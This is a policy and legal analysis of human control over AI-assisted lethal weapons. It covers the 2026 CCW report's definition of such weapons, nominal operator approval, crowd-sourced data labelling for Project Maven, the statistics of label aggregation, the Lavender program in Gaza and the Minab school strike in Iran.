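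Human Rights Watch called the same report "significantly watered down" and blamed states including Russia and the United States. According to the organisation, the final version dropped references to design and development, to ethical considerations, and to predictability, reliability, explainability and traceability. It also narrowed the relevant law from all international law to international humanitarian law.

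Some of this happened in the last two days. On 3 September, in a session transcribed in the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), Armenia's delegate welcomed the draft's safeguards on reliability, and Switzerland's warned that further deletions could bring down the whole package. In den Bosch had already removed a paragraph that morning, which dealt with manufacturing among other things, because some states rejected "shall" as treaty language and "should" risked weakening their existing duties. Austria's delegate regretted the removal and later complained that a few delegations had proposed fundamental changes at the last minute.

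Human Rights Watch's list of deletions does not include the items on time and area limits, deactivation, interfaces or automation bias. In den Bosch's summary also mentions measures for exercising control and reducing risk, so all four items probably survived in some form. After so much late bargaining, though, the December wording is a poor guide to how strict they are. The evidence is firmer for the item on mission parameters, which Türkiye's delegate cited as paragraph 36D a few hours before the adoption.

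In its statement that evening, recorded in a United Nations transcript, Türkiye also explained what it thought it was agreeing to. It said the references to control and human judgement "do not establish new legal standards" and should not be read as requiring constant direct human control in every phase of a weapon's use. Türkiye reads "must" in the text as restating duties that states already have. Portugal, which liked the text much better, had told the group the day before that it was not developing new international law. Both are right about the report's legal status. An operator who approves attacks without looking at them may well be breaking the law of armed conflict, but the report creates no additional duty for the operator to break.

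### A tap on "approve"

Suppose the force in the valley replaces the drone's stop button with an approve button. The software finds trucks, classifies them and shows each one in a box on the operator's screen. The operator taps "approve" every few seconds, and the drone does not fire without a tap.

A government could argue that this drone falls outside the definition because a person operates it and each attack happens only because that person taps. The definition sets no standard for how well informed or attentive an intervention must be. The drafting history also supports the argument, since the group did not keep an earlier sentence on nominal input. If a weapon must identify, select and engage targets on its own to meet the definition, a token human contribution to just one of these steps might be enough to exclude it. Sari raised this concern about the June 2026 draft in the Lieber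 Institute's *Target Selection by Machines* (2026) and proposed reducing the list of verbs to "select" and "engage", with identification understood as part of selection.

The opposite argument relies on the word "capable". According to the United Nations transcript, in den Bosch put on record before the adoption that the definition is about what a system can do, whatever its purpose or primary function. On this argument, if a commander can switch off the approval step in software, the drone is capable of attacking without anyone's intervention and is a lethal autonomous weapon system even while somebody is tapping to approve.

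In den Bosch's explanation of the sub-paragraph on targets also supports those who would include the drone in the definition. A weapon may fall outside the definition if it attacks a "specific group of targets", such as a particular formation, but the people planning or carrying out the attack must "have themselves determined" that group. If they only name a class of targets and the system picks within it, the weapon stays within the definition. An operator who accepts whatever the software has boxed has hardly determined the targets. However, the explanation covers how people choose targets, not what counts as an intervention once the software has chosen.

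The argument from capability seems stronger if the drone's approval step can be removed, but the wording supports the government's position if the drone really cannot fire without the tap. The drone with the four-second stop button is clearly inside the definition, because it attacks if the operator does nothing. Oddly, replacing that button with one marked "approve" may take the drone outside the definition. The change helps when the operator is distracted, because the drone then does not attack, but an operator who taps at everything protects the farmer no better than one who never presses stop.

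Bringing back the 2024 sentence would have a drawback. If "nominal" described how an operator behaves, the same weapon could meet the definition on one shift and not on the next, and a state buying it could not know in advance which rules applied. The sentence would work better if it referred to things a reviewer can examine before use, such as how long each target stays on the screen, how many targets arrive in an hour, and whether the operator can see the raw footage.

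Changing "and" to "or" would also close the gap. A bill introduced in the U.S. Congress defines an autonomous weapon system as one that can "identify, select, or engage targets" without further intervention. Under that definition, the drone counts as autonomous once it picks out trucks by itself, no matter who taps afterwards. Taken literally, the definition would also cover a homing missile that a pilot has aimed at a particular aircraft, because the missile completes the engagement alone.

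### A brain signal in place of the tap

The same drone could receive approval through a brain–computer interface, a device that turns brain signals into commands or data. With an active interface, the operator deliberately imagines a command, such as moving a hand, and the device reads it. If the device reads it correctly, this is an intervention in the same sense as pressing a button.

A reactive interface reads the brain's automatic response to something the operator sees, which can come before the operator has decided anything. "Intervention" ordinarily means something a person does, and an automatic response is closer to a blink than to an order. On that view, the headset is one more sensor among the components "operating together", and the weapon meets the definition. This seems the better interpretation, but the wording does not compel it, and a government could still argue that the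 weapon falls outside the definition because it fires only with a human contribution. The 2024 sentence on nominal input would have made the better interpretation much easier to defend.

The law of armed conflict applies in full whether or not a weapon meets the definition. The additional limits in the Geneva text do not apply to a weapon outside the definition, nor would those of a later instrument that used the same definition. Among systems that meet it, the text prohibits only those that cannot comply with the law and regulates the others.

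### Who checks the particular truck

A related dispute is over how much of the legal checking a person must do. Sari divides the duty to verify a target, one of the precautions the law requires, into four parts: gathering information, assessing its reliability, deciding how the law classifies the target, and confirming that this particular object is the one the force is about to attack. The last part, which Sari calls individuation, is the hard one for autonomous weapons. Rocket launchers may be lawful targets as a class, but the object a sensor has just detected could be an ice-cream van.

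Sari's example is the Israeli Harpy, a drone that circles over an area looking for radar emissions. People decide beforehand that hostile radars are military objectives, store their signatures and set how close a match must be. The Harpy then finds an emitter, compares it with the stored signatures and dives on it if the match is close enough, but breaks off if the radar stops transmitting. Nobody can verify that emitter at launch, because nobody knows yet which one it will be. Sari concludes that the machine must carry out part of the verification.

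The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) holds that only humans may judge whether a strike is lawful. As Sari describes its position, when users activate an autonomous weapon they must be satisfied that every strike it might make, anywhere in its area and at any time in its mission, will be lawful. The ICRC therefore wants tight limits on targets, area and duration. In *A Key Opportunity to Prevent the Development of Unacceptable Autonomous Weapons* (2026), it also warns that users of these weapons "likely will not know who or what will be struck". Sari objects that if legal checks can't be finished before activation and machines may never do them, no autonomous weapon could be lawful, a conclusion the ICRC does not draw.

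The objection is serious for a drone that searches a whole valley, but weaker for one confined for twenty minutes to a road that only the enemy uses, because a commander can come close to knowing what that drone will find.

The two sides also interpret the phrase "assessment of legal obligations by a human" differently. Sari requires a human to be answerable for the assessment but not to perform every part of it, whereas the ICRC's approach requires a human to make the assessment. An operator who taps "approve" every few seconds could satisfy Sari's version, because someone's name is attached to each attack, but would fail the ICRC's, because nobody has assessed anything. Sari would allow a task to be handed to a machine only if the operator can anticipate how the machine will perform and account for its performance afterwards. The June 2026 draft supported this condition by requiring the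 weapon's critical functions to be adequately predictable, reliable, traceable and explainable. Human Rights Watch reports that the final version omits these four terms, and without them the argument for delegation loses the safeguard it relied on.

### The Review Conference of November 2026

The CCW's members met in Geneva from 16 November to decide what to do with the report. In September, Human Rights Watch had counted 76 states that supported moving to negotiations on binding rules, including 70 of the convention's members, a majority of its membership. During the conference, the campaign coalition Stop Killer Robots raised the figure to 98 in *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*. The legal news service Jurist describes these as states that support a binding instrument or are open to negotiating one.

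Brazil, Mexico, Panama, Austria, Belgium, Ireland and New Zealand led the push for a binding protocol. They wanted negotiations to finish within a year, according to Bot Mutiny's *UN Autonomous Weapons Treaty Talks Collapse in Geneva* (2026), which relays reporting by the Guardian. The United States preferred voluntary norms. Russia raised procedural objections and argued that existing law already governs these weapons. After an all-night session, the conference gave up on a treaty mandate shortly before five in the morning on Saturday 21 November.

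Delegates instead told the expert group to draw up an instrument by consensus during 2027 and 2028. Jurist reports that they will decide only after the drafting is finished whether it will be a binding protocol or a non-binding framework. The Swiss ambassador Julien Thöni, who presided, defended the result as a "significant step forward". The ICRC regretted the lack of "a clear and immediate negotiation mandate", and Stop Killer Robots called the mandate diluted.

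Thöni's view has some merit. In September the Russian delegate wanted the group to remain "a forum for discussions", and drafting an instrument goes further than that. But the states that cut the September report can use the same consensus rule to cut the next text, even before they know whether it will bind them. The new mandate leaves time to deal with nominal input, because paragraph 25 allows later changes to the definition.

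### American and Russian policy in the meantime

Until an instrument exists, each state's own policy largely determines what its operators must do beyond the general law. US Directive 3000.09 has been in its present form since January 2023, unless the Pentagon has replaced it under the presidential order of June 2026. The order's 90-day period expired on 3 September, the day before the Geneva session ended. The Congressional Research Service points out that the directive's categories do not depend on how advanced the technology is. A "fire and forget" missile counts as semi-autonomous because a person has chosen its target, even though nobody guides it afterwards.

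The tap on "approve" is as hard to classify under the directive as under the Geneva text. The drone is semi-autonomous, with a human in the loop, if accepting the software's proposal counts as selecting a target, but not if the software has already done the selecting. As Sari (2026) notes in *Target Selection by Autonomous Weapons Systems*, the directive defines an operator as a person who operates a platform or weapon system. That definition requires the operator to be human, but not to have weighed anything before approving. The directive's general demand for "appropriate levels of human judgment" could rule out an operator who weighs nothing, depending on who decides what is appropriate.

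Russia also endorses human control in principle. Its delegate told the United Nations preparatory meeting in September that such control is an important element in complying with the law of armed conflict, but that its forms and methods "should be left up to states to decide" and no new restrictions are needed. The American directive at least gives outsiders definitions and a standard to hold the Pentagon to. Under the Russian position, a government could decide that a tap every few seconds counts as control, and other states would have no agreed standard for objecting. Austria's delegate argued for legal clarity at the same meeting and warned that a "myriad of national approaches and interpretations" could undermine international law.

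## Crowd workers who labelled images for Project Maven

An operator who taps "approve" is judging a box that software has drawn around a truck. The software was trained on a great many pictures that people had labelled, some as "truck" and some as "rocket launcher", and it picks up the labellers' mistakes along with their knowledge. In Project Maven, the Pentagon's effort to find objects in drone video, some of the labellers were crowd workers who didn't know they were working for the military.

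### What Google sent to the crowd

The Pentagon started Maven in April 2017 because its analysts had far more video than they could watch. That summer, the project's chief, Marine colonel Drew Cukor, said the software would begin with 38 classes of object, and he hoped it would let one analyst do the work of two or even three. According to the US Department of Defense's *Project Maven to Deploy Computer Algorithms to War Zone by Year's End*, he called preparing and labelling the data "inherently governmental", a term US law uses for work that officials must do themselves. But he also mentioned a labelling company that would provide services on the Pentagon's networks.

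By October, crowd workers from the public were doing some of the labelling. Emails obtained by The Intercept show that Google, which was developing software for Maven, sent raw images and instructions to the company CrowdFlower, later renamed Figure Eight. The images came from wide-area motion imagery, which films an area as large as a town in one view. The work began to produce results over the next month, as engineers improved the workers' guidelines.

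Figure Eight offered short, repetitive tasks to anyone who signed up. For Maven, workers identified buildings, trees and other objects so that Google's program could learn to tell them apart. According to leaked documents, the intended product would let an official "click on a building and see everything associated with it", including people and vehicles. Workers would have had little reason to guess this from the labelling tasks.

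Crowd-work sites paid as little as $1 an hour, though The Intercept gives no rate for the Maven images. Nearly all the sites classed workers as contractors, who had no right to a minimum wage, overtime or benefits. Figure Eight had many workers in Venezuela, Indonesia and Russia as well as the United States, so Russians may have helped train the Pentagon's software.

Will Pleskow, an account executive at Figure Eight, confirmed in 2018 that the workers did not know that Google was the customer or that the military was involved. Most customers stayed anonymous. A former worker recalled that instructions usually gave a reason for a task, such as helping machines to recognise a product, but did not name the company that would receive the data. The firm also labelled images for driverless cars, so workers who wondered about the purpose of the Maven images might naturally have guessed that they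 were for driverless cars too.

Google's employees found out what Maven was and protested. Several resigned, and Google announced that it would not renew the contract. Pleskow knew of no similar discontent among the crowd workers. They may not have minded, but they also had no colleagues nearby and often did not know which of their tasks had been for Maven.

Even the official description of the project would have given the crowd workers an incomplete account of its purpose. In 2017 Cukor said publicly that AI would not be selecting targets in combat "any time soon". *Inside the rise of Project Maven and AI warfare* (Manson, 2026) reports that Cukor and his backers intended from the outset to use AI to help target people and objects. Both can be true, since a program that helps an officer find a target leaves the selection to the officer. The Intercept traced the crowd's labels to Maven but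 not to any particular strike.

### Somali transcripts and a spy plane

The evidence about Appen, an Australian company with a reported workforce of a million, covers more years but is weaker on how the work was used. The Pulitzer Center's *Gig Workers in Africa Have Been Helping the US Military* (2026) found $17 million of military contracts between 2005 and 2020, all for language projects. One, worth $145,000, was for work connected with the Rivet Joint, an American aircraft that intercepts radar signals and communications. Two others mention Somali, including one for a database of telephone conversations with transcripts, used to build speech recognition.

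A man whom the reporters call Ismail transcribed Somali recordings for Appen between 2015 and 2018 while living in Kakuma, a refugee camp in Kenya. The recordings were about two minutes long, often muffled, and on subjects as varied as a market and security in a city. Ismail and his friends asked one another what the work was for but could not figure it out. Managers at Appen often knew little more.

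The reporters could not establish whether Ismail's tasks belonged to a defence contract. They also don't know whether Appen's data helped to process signals that the Rivet Joint had intercepted, or was used only to test a new capability or train the crew. They found nothing to connect the Somali contracts with the aircraft. The documents prove that Appen sold language data to the US military and that its workers didn't know which customers they served, but don't link any worker's task to a weapon.

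### Cleared workers and ready-made labels

The National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, which analyses satellite and aerial imagery for the US government, took over Maven in 2022, according to Breaking Defense's *Startup Enabled Intelligence nabs NGA’s $708 million AI training contract*. In 2024 the agency sought bids for Sequoia, its largest labelling contract so far, worth up to $708 million over as many as seven years. The agency's announcement states that Maven's algorithms "rely heavily on robust data labeling" (NGA, 2024). Enabled Intelligence, a Virginia company, won the contract in September 2025. Washington Technology's *Enabled Intelligence books $708M data labeling contract* (2025) describes the company as a provider of sensitive and classified labelling.

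Classified images require workers with security clearances, who at least know they are working for the government. They can also have training that an anonymous crowd lacks. Outsiders cannot easily judge whether they make fewer mistakes. The company's chief executive, Peter Kant, promises "precise, unbiased data labeling", but the agency posted its full requirements on a classified website.

Armed forces and companies can also buy data that is already labelled. In June 2026 Enabled Intelligence began offering more than half a million hours of labelled drone footage from Ukraine to approved users there, in the United States and in other NATO countries. The company's Peter Kant did not disclose where the footage came from, according to DefenseScoop's *Data from ‘half a million hours of Ukraine conflict drone footage’* (2026).

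Ukraine's defence ministry runs a similar service, Avengers Labs, which holds more than 5 million annotated battlefield frames. *Ukraine's deadly AI training platform for drone tech opens to UK companies* (Livingstone, 2026) reports that British companies gained access in September 2026, but they have to train their models inside a secure system and cannot download the data. A defence source told Janes (2026) that Britain was considering the data for "decision support and target identification functions". A British operator could then depend on labels made by people in another country whom neither the operator nor the software company has met.

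A developer of drone AI for Ukraine's National Guard, who uses the name Walrus, told Euromaidan Press (*9,000 drones, terabytes a day*) that the quality of data and labels matters far more than the quality of the model. Developers there complained that battlefield data is very uneven. A system trained on the Avengers data detects about 70 percent of enemy targets in real time, according to Euromaidan Press' *Ukraine's new AI platform trains weapons on five million frames*. That figure doesn't count false detections. A detector can find 70 percent of launchers and still mark many farm trucks as targets, which puts farmers in danger.

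### From a label to a box on the screen

Suppose that, two years before the attack in the valley, five workers see a picture of a different truck with long tubes on its back. It is a farm truck carrying pipes. Three workers mark it "rocket launcher" and two mark it "truck". Several things then happen before an operator sees a box:

1. A program combines the five answers into one. If it uses a simple majority vote, the training file records "rocket launcher".
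2. The model makes a guess about the picture, and the training software compares the guess with the file. It adjusts the model's internal numbers so that the next guess comes closer to "rocket launcher", and repeats this over millions of pictures.
3. Engineers test the model on labelled pictures that it has not seen. If the same workers labelled the test pictures, a mistake that they share counts as a correct answer, and the model gets a good mark for repeating it.
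4. In use, the model assigns scores to the objects in each new frame. If the score for "rocket launcher" is above a threshold, the display draws a box around the object.

The two votes for "truck" disappeared at the first step. The operator may see a score of 93 percent next to the box. This score is the model's output for a new picture of a truck that nobody has labelled, not a count of labellers. It depends on how closely the picture resembles those labelled "rocket launcher" in the file.

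When labellers disagree about an object, engineers can train the model on the split, such as 60 percent launcher and 40 percent truck, which tends to lower its score for similar objects. They can also correct labels later. Maven repeated a cycle of labelling, model-building and user feedback, according to the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists. But the cycle corrects only mistakes that somebody notices, and training on the split helps only where labellers disagreed.

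### Why a bigger crowd may not help

Labelling companies ask several people about the same picture because a majority is usually more accurate than one person. Take five labellers who are each right 80 percent of the time and whose mistakes are independent, so that one person's error makes nobody else's more likely. The majority is right if three, four or all five of them are right:

10 × 0.8³ × 0.2² + 5 × 0.8⁴ × 0.2 + 0.8⁵ = 0.942

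The 10 is the number of ways to pick which three labellers are right, and the 5 is the number of ways to pick which four are right. The crowd labels 94.2 percent of pictures correctly, compared with 80 percent for one person.

Now suppose that one picture in ten fools everybody. If each labeller still gets 80 pictures in every 100 right, those 80 must all come from the other 90, which is an accuracy of 88.9 percent on those pictures. A majority of five labellers is then right on 98.8 percent of them. The majority is always wrong on the pictures that fool everybody, so its overall accuracy is 0.9 × 98.8, or about 89 percent.

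| Labellers per picture | Majority right, independent mistakes | Majority right, one picture in ten fools everybody |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80.0% | 80.0% |
| 3 | 89.6% | 86.9% |
| 5 | 94.2% | 89.0% |
| 9 | 98.0% | 89.9% |
| No limit | approaches 100% | approaches 90% |

However many workers the company hires, the majority answer is never right more than 90 percent of the time. Because of the shared blind spot, five labellers who all give the same answer are wrong about one time in six, compared with about one in a thousand if their mistakes were independent. Even a record of every vote would not show which of these unanimous answers are wrong.

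Labellers can make the same mistake without ever talking to each other. Earth Imaging Journal's *Crowdsourcing Satellite Imagery* describes how Tomnod, a platform on which volunteers searched satellite images, had each person work alone and treated agreement as a reason for confidence. Its uses included detecting vehicles and human activity for defence. Working alone prevents people from copying one another, but everyone still sees the same blurred picture from the same angle. On a paid job they also follow the same instructions. If the guidelines describe a launcher as a truck with long tubes, and nobody in the crowd has seen how farmers in the valley move irrigation pipes, every labeller can mistake a truck carrying pipes for a launcher.

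*Limitations of majority agreement in crowdsourced image interpretation* (Salk, Sturn and colleagues, 2016) studied an online game in which 2,738 volunteers judged whether pictures, many of them satellite images, contained any cropland. Experts checked 343 pictures, chosen to include many difficult ones. The volunteers' majority disagreed with the experts on 22 percent of them.

Independent mistakes could hardly produce that result. On pictures that the experts found easy, about 77 percent of the volunteers' answers were right, and nearly all the checked pictures had more than 30 answers. If 31 people each had that accuracy and made mistakes independently, their majority would be wrong on about one picture in 2,000. Harder pictures don't explain the gap either, because they made up only 15 percent of the pictures that the experts thought anyone could classify. The 22 percent shows that a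 large crowd can be confidently wrong, but it is not an estimate for military images, or even for the whole game, because the researchers deliberately picked hard cases.

The scoring may have made this worse. Players lost a point if they went against a strong majority, so they had a reason to learn the crowd's habits. They could answer "maybe" but seldom did, even when clouds hid the land completely, and many answered "no" instead. The equivalent of "maybe" matters in military labelling, because a guess recorded as "launcher" doesn't show the labeller's doubt. The law of armed conflict requires attackers to treat a person, or an object such as a house, as civilian in case of doubt.

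### Giving reliable labellers more weight

A better method than a simple vote gives more weight to labellers who are usually right. Dawid and Skene published a well-known version in 1979 that needs no answer key. It starts with a provisional answer for each picture, estimates each labeller's error rate by comparing their answers with the provisional ones, and then recalculates the answers with more weight on the reliable labellers. It repeats the last two steps until the results stop changing.

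The weights can make a big difference. If the two possible answers are equally likely, labellers make mistakes independently and their error rates are known, the best weight for each labeller is the natural logarithm of their odds of being right. A labeller who is right 95 percent of the time has odds of 19 to 1 and a weight of 2.94, which is more than the combined weight of seven labellers who are each right 60 percent of the time and have a weight of 0.41.

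This works well against inattention, but Salk and colleagues doubt that any such procedure could correct the labels on pictures where the crowd is confidently wrong. If four labellers call the farm truck a launcher and the fifth recognises the pipes, the program counts the fifth answer as an error and gives that person's later answers less weight. The one labeller who knows about farming therefore has less influence on the pictures where that knowledge is needed.

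Salk and colleagues recommend checking labellers' accuracy by mixing in pictures that experts have already classified. This requires reliable expert answers, and experts are not always sure either. The two experts in the farmland study contradicted each other on 7 percent of the pictures, and on another 27 percent one gave a definite answer while the other chose "maybe". On a different set of difficult images, experts reached a strong majority on 81 percent and public volunteers on 37 percent, according to GISCorps, a volunteer mapping organisation. That comparison favours the experts because the organisers had picked images on which non-experts disagreed. Agreement among experts also does not prove that they are right, and when a truck is filmed in enemy territory, there may be no one who can go and check.

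The labels behind Lavender, an Israeli program that scores people rather than pictures, raise the same difficulty, and there is even less chance of checking them by eye.

### Reports from people who can see the target

Ukraine also uses a crowd during attacks, through a phone app called ePPO. A civilian who sees or hears a drone or missile chooses the type of target, points the phone towards it and presses a red button (The Jerusalem Post). Perepechko cites a Ukrainian deputy defence minister who says the report appears on air-defence officers' maps within two to seven seconds (*The "ePPO" application helps to close the Ukrainian sky by 80%*). Software combines reports to estimate the target's direction and speed, and civilians on the predicted path get a warning ten minutes ahead. According to Small Wars Journal (2026), the app had received more than 4 million reports by December 2025, and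 it has over 850,000 verified users.

These users know far more about their contribution than the Maven workers did, because they know what the report is for and are reporting on the particular object that the military may shoot down. Officers can compare the reports with radar, which makes mistakes for different reasons than people do. A whole village might still mistake a friendly drone for a hostile one, but radar gives officers some chance of catching such shared errors.

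The users also take a legal risk. Additional Protocol I protects civilians from attack except "for such time as they take a direct part in hostilities". In October 2022 Ukrainian forces reportedly used data from the ePPO app to shoot down a Kalibr cruise missile. Michael Schmitt and Casey Biggerstaff discuss the case in the Lieber Institute's *Are Civilians Reporting With Cell Phones Directly Participating in Hostilities?* (2022) and conclude that people who use ePPO sometimes take a direct part. If so, Russian forces could lawfully attack them while they are doing it. Opinio Juris' *Learning Lessons from Ukraine* (2025) argues instead that civilians who pass information through such apps participate directly only in exceptional circumstances.

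Much depends on how directly a report leads to harm. One test in the ICRC's 2009 guidance is whether an act causes the harm in one causal step or is an integral part of a coordinated operation that does. A sighting that lets a crew aim at a missile comes close to meeting this test, while one of several hundred reports that merely confirm a radar track seems much further from it. The words "for such time" also leave it unclear whether someone who reports every night regains protection each morning.

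Winther and Nilsson, two Swedish researchers, add that Russia might put detained users on trial under its own law. Ukrainians may reasonably decide that the app is worth the danger, but only if someone has told them about the danger. Lawyers have begun to discuss whether a state must warn its own civilians, for example in the Lieber Institute's *A State’s Legal Duty to Warn its own Civilians* (2023).

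### Are labellers humans in the loop?

Figure Eight marketed its service as "human-in-the-loop", which is a fair description in machine learning, since people supply judgements that the software cannot yet make. There is also a serious argument for applying the term to weapons, because labellers distinguish launchers from farm trucks thousands of times. If they do this well, the drone will not attack a farmer even when its operator is inattentive. The tracking condition and the American idea of implementing judgement through automation both allow for this argument, because labelling is one way to build human judgement into the machine.

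The case against treating labelling as human control is stronger. Labellers command nothing and cannot foresee or stop an attack, and the Maven workers didn't know there would be any. It would be unfair to hold them responsible for a death. Their one advantage over the operator is that they usually look at a picture before any machine has suggested an answer. They lose that advantage if a model draws the boxes first and they are paid only to correct them.

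The law of armed conflict also distinguishes between contributing to an attack and contributing to a force's general capacity to attack. Under the ICRC's guidance, designing or producing weapons does not normally count as direct participation, and labelling training images for an unknown customer is more like that work than like reporting a missile overhead. It would be odd for a government to treat labellers as too remote to be direct participants and also count them as the humans who control the weapon.

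Labellers affect how often the weapon is wrong, but they don't control it. A government that relies on judgement built into the software should have to show whose judgement it was and what conditions they worked under. Article 36 reviewers could ask who labelled the images, whether they could answer "can't tell", and how the model performs on pictures that independent experts have checked, including pictures of local farm vehicles. Maven's successor, the Maven Smart System, which US forces used in the 2026 war on Iran, draws on more than 150 data feeds and the work of more than fifty companies, according to Manson. No officer could therefore reconstruct all this during an attack, but engineers could put some of the results on the screen. The operator in the valley would learn more from a note that the model mistakes one pipe truck in eight for a launcher than from a score of 93 percent.

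## Officers approving targets nominated by a machine in Gaza and Iran

For Israeli strikes in Gaza from October 2023 and US strikes in Iran from February 2026, officers accepted or refused targets that software had helped to find. This is the simplest form of human approval, so it gives a baseline for more unusual arrangements, in which people steer swarms or a device reads their brain signals. The evidence comes largely from anonymous officers and officials. The Israeli military denies much of what they say about Gaza, and the Pentagon has not published its findings on the worst known mistake in Iran.

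### How Lavender scored people

*'Lavender'* (2024), an investigation by +972 Magazine and the Hebrew-language outlet Local Call, described a program that the Israeli military used to mark suspected members of Hamas and Palestinian Islamic Jihad. The investigation's sources were six Israeli intelligence officers who had worked with AI targeting tools during the war. The Guardian's report, archived in the AI Incident Database, relies on the same six people, so it isn't independent confirmation.

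According to the officers, Lavender gave almost everyone in Gaza a score from 1 to 100 for how likely they were to be a militant. Human Rights Watch (2024) believes that Lavender, or a closely related tool, uses positive unlabeled learning. A model that tells launchers from trucks normally learns from labelled examples of both. With this method, the engineers have labels only for people the military already suspects. Everyone else is unlabelled and may be a civilian or an undiscovered militant. The software looks for features that are more common among the labelled people, then gives high scores to others who share them. Because nobody in the training data is a confirmed civilian, engineers can't use those data to count how many civilians the model wrongly marks as militants.

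A 2021 book by Yossi Sariel, then head of the Israeli signals intelligence unit 8200, describes a very similar machine without naming Lavender. Its examples of suspicious features include sharing a chat group with a known militant and often changing phones or addresses. But civilians also change address when they flee their homes, and one of the officers said that Palestinians change phones all the time during a war.

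A source who had worked with the team that trained Lavender said the team applied the label "Hamas operative" loosely, using data on employees of the Hamas-run Internal Security Ministry and counting civil defence workers as operatives. Crowd workers on Project Maven could mislabel a truck because they did not know what they were looking at, but if the source is right, Lavender's engineers chose a definition that included civilians. The model would then give higher scores to other civilians who used their phones in similar ways.

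### Twenty seconds for each name

The sources said that about two weeks into the war, intelligence staff manually checked a random sample of several hundred people Lavender had marked and judged that 90 percent were affiliated with Hamas. The army then let officers adopt the program's lists without examining the intelligence behind each name. At its peak, Lavender marked about 37,000 people. If one in ten was a mistake, about 3,700 people were wrongly marked, though this figure doesn't estimate how many of them were attacked.

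A sample of that size is large enough to estimate an average. With 300 people, the margin of error would be three or four percentage points. A more serious weakness is that the result depends on what the checkers counted as affiliation. If they used the loose definition in the training data, they counted a civil defence worker on the list as correctly identified.

The result also applies only to the threshold in use when the staff drew the sample. A senior officer whom the magazine calls B. said that on days without enough targets, "we attacked at a lower threshold". People with lower scores resemble the known militants less, so mistakes are probably more common among them.

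B. described spending about 20 seconds on each name, dozens of times a day. The only check was whether the target was a man, usually by listening to a voice. The military wings of the two groups have no women, so a woman on the list was probably an error. If 100 names in 1,000 were wrong and 20 of those belonged to women, the check would remove the 20 and pass the other 80. It could not catch what B. called a common error, in which a militant had given his phone to a son or brother. B. claimed to have had "zero added value as a human, apart from being a stamp of approval".

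If this account is accurate, it is a clear example of nominal approval. The main problem was that the army did not require officers to open the intelligence file and check why a person had a high score. Giving officers ten minutes to establish that a voice was male would have protected no more civilians.

The sources also said that during the first weeks, the army allowed officers to kill up to 15 or 20 civilians along with each junior militant. With a fixed allowance, the army judges proportionality once for thousands of attacks, although the law requires a judgement for each one. A second program, "Where's Daddy?", alerted officers when a marked person entered the family home. One source entered about 1,200 people into the tracking system without asking a superior because the number of attacks had fallen.

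An officer called E. said that the mass bombing of junior militants lasted only a week or two before the army stopped it to save bombs. Others said that the blanket approval of Lavender's lists came about two weeks into the war, which leaves little time for the two to overlap. The six officers agree that Lavender was central to the bombing, but their accounts are a poor basis for estimating how many attacks followed a 20-second check.

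### The Israeli military's denial

The Israel Defense Forces (IDF) told the Guardian that Lavender is "simply a database whose purpose is to cross-reference intelligence sources". It denied using AI to identify terrorist operatives or to predict whether a person is one. According to a longer explanation by the IDF (2024), last updated in October 2026, an analyst independently examines the evidence and identifies the target, an authorised intelligence officer approves it, and an operational commander decides whether to strike. The IDF says that an entry in Lavender cannot be the sole basis for an attack, and that commanders assess the expected civilian harm for each strike.

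The denial about prediction is hard to reconcile with a 2023 lecture in which the head of AI at Unit 8200 described a machine-learning tool "for finding new terrorists". "We rank the results and determine the threshold," the officer said, according to +972 Magazine, adding that people make the final decisions. Opinio Juris' *Expedient or Reckless?* (2024) also observes that the military does not appear to deny using digital technology to produce targets on a large scale. The lecture is evidence that a scoring tool exists, but the only evidence for the 20-second checks is the anonymous testimony. Human Rights Watch could not document when the tools were used or what other intelligence the officers consulted.

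Much of the IDF's explanation describes what its procedures require, but officers could still skip a required examination. The sources, however, said that the army had lifted the requirement, not that they had broken it, while the IDF says that an independent examination of each target is required in every case. Logs of how long each file stayed open, which reports the analyst read and how many names analysts refused would do much to settle the matter.

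*What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Resnick Samotin, 2026) says the early reports of officers having only seconds to decide were probably wrong. Citing later press reporting, it attributes the use of Lavender to the confidence levels that Israeli commanders accepted. This shifts responsibility to commanders, but it does not make the officer at the screen a better safeguard. B. said officers stopped spending longer on each target because the system was usually right and their superiors wanted more targets, and never mentioned a time limit.

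### Maven and the school in Minab

In Iran, US forces used the Maven Smart System, a Palantir program that combines intelligence and helps staff plan strikes. Albergotti (2026), in *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*, writes that Maven can suggest targets, rank them and propose munitions, reducing hours or days of work to minutes. According to Kahn and colleagues, twenty people from a US Army corps used it before the war to match the performance of a targeting cell that had needed more than two thousand people in the 2003 invasion of Iraq. With so few staff, far fewer people see each target and could object to it.

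In the first 24 hours of the war, which began on 28 February 2026, US and Israeli forces struck more than 1,000 targets with Maven's help, and 13,000 within a month, according to *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026). A thousand targets in a day averages one every 86 seconds. This rate doesn't show how long an officer spent on each target, because many officers worked at once and US Central Command had compiled much of its target list over decades.

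Missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab that first morning, during lessons. Airwars (2026), a group that tracks civilian deaths, counts at least 157 people killed, the vast majority of them children. O'Connor gives 156, including 120 children. Early reports put the toll at 175 or more. According to Just Security, the principal reportedly moved pupils to a prayer room after the first impact, and the second strike hit that room.

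There is strong evidence that the missiles were American. The weapon was a Tomahawk cruise missile, and neither Iran nor Israel has any, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). A preliminary Pentagon inquiry attributed the deaths to a US "targeting error", Turse reported in March in *Pentagon Report* (2026). By June, however, the US government had publicly said only that the attack "correlated" with its strikes on a base of Iran's Revolutionary Guard, according to Airwars. Lawmakers demanded the full findings in July (Stewart and Ali, 2026, *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike*), but the Pentagon had not released them by 26 November. A UN mission found grounds to believe that the strike was a war crime, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026), but no court has ruled on it.

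Press reports give a fairly consistent account of the cause, though nearly all of it comes from unnamed officials:

- *Outdated intelligence.* The target data still showed the school as part of the Revolutionary Guard compound next to it. Officers at Central Command reportedly used those data to set the coordinates without checking them against current imagery, according to Just Security.
- *A missed note.* An analyst had noticed changes at the site years earlier, but the note went unread and the databases were not connected, according to a Los Angeles Times report summarised by The Decoder.
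- *Ignored warnings.* Three sources told CNN that senior officers had disregarded repeated warnings to verify old intelligence again, as The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026) relates.

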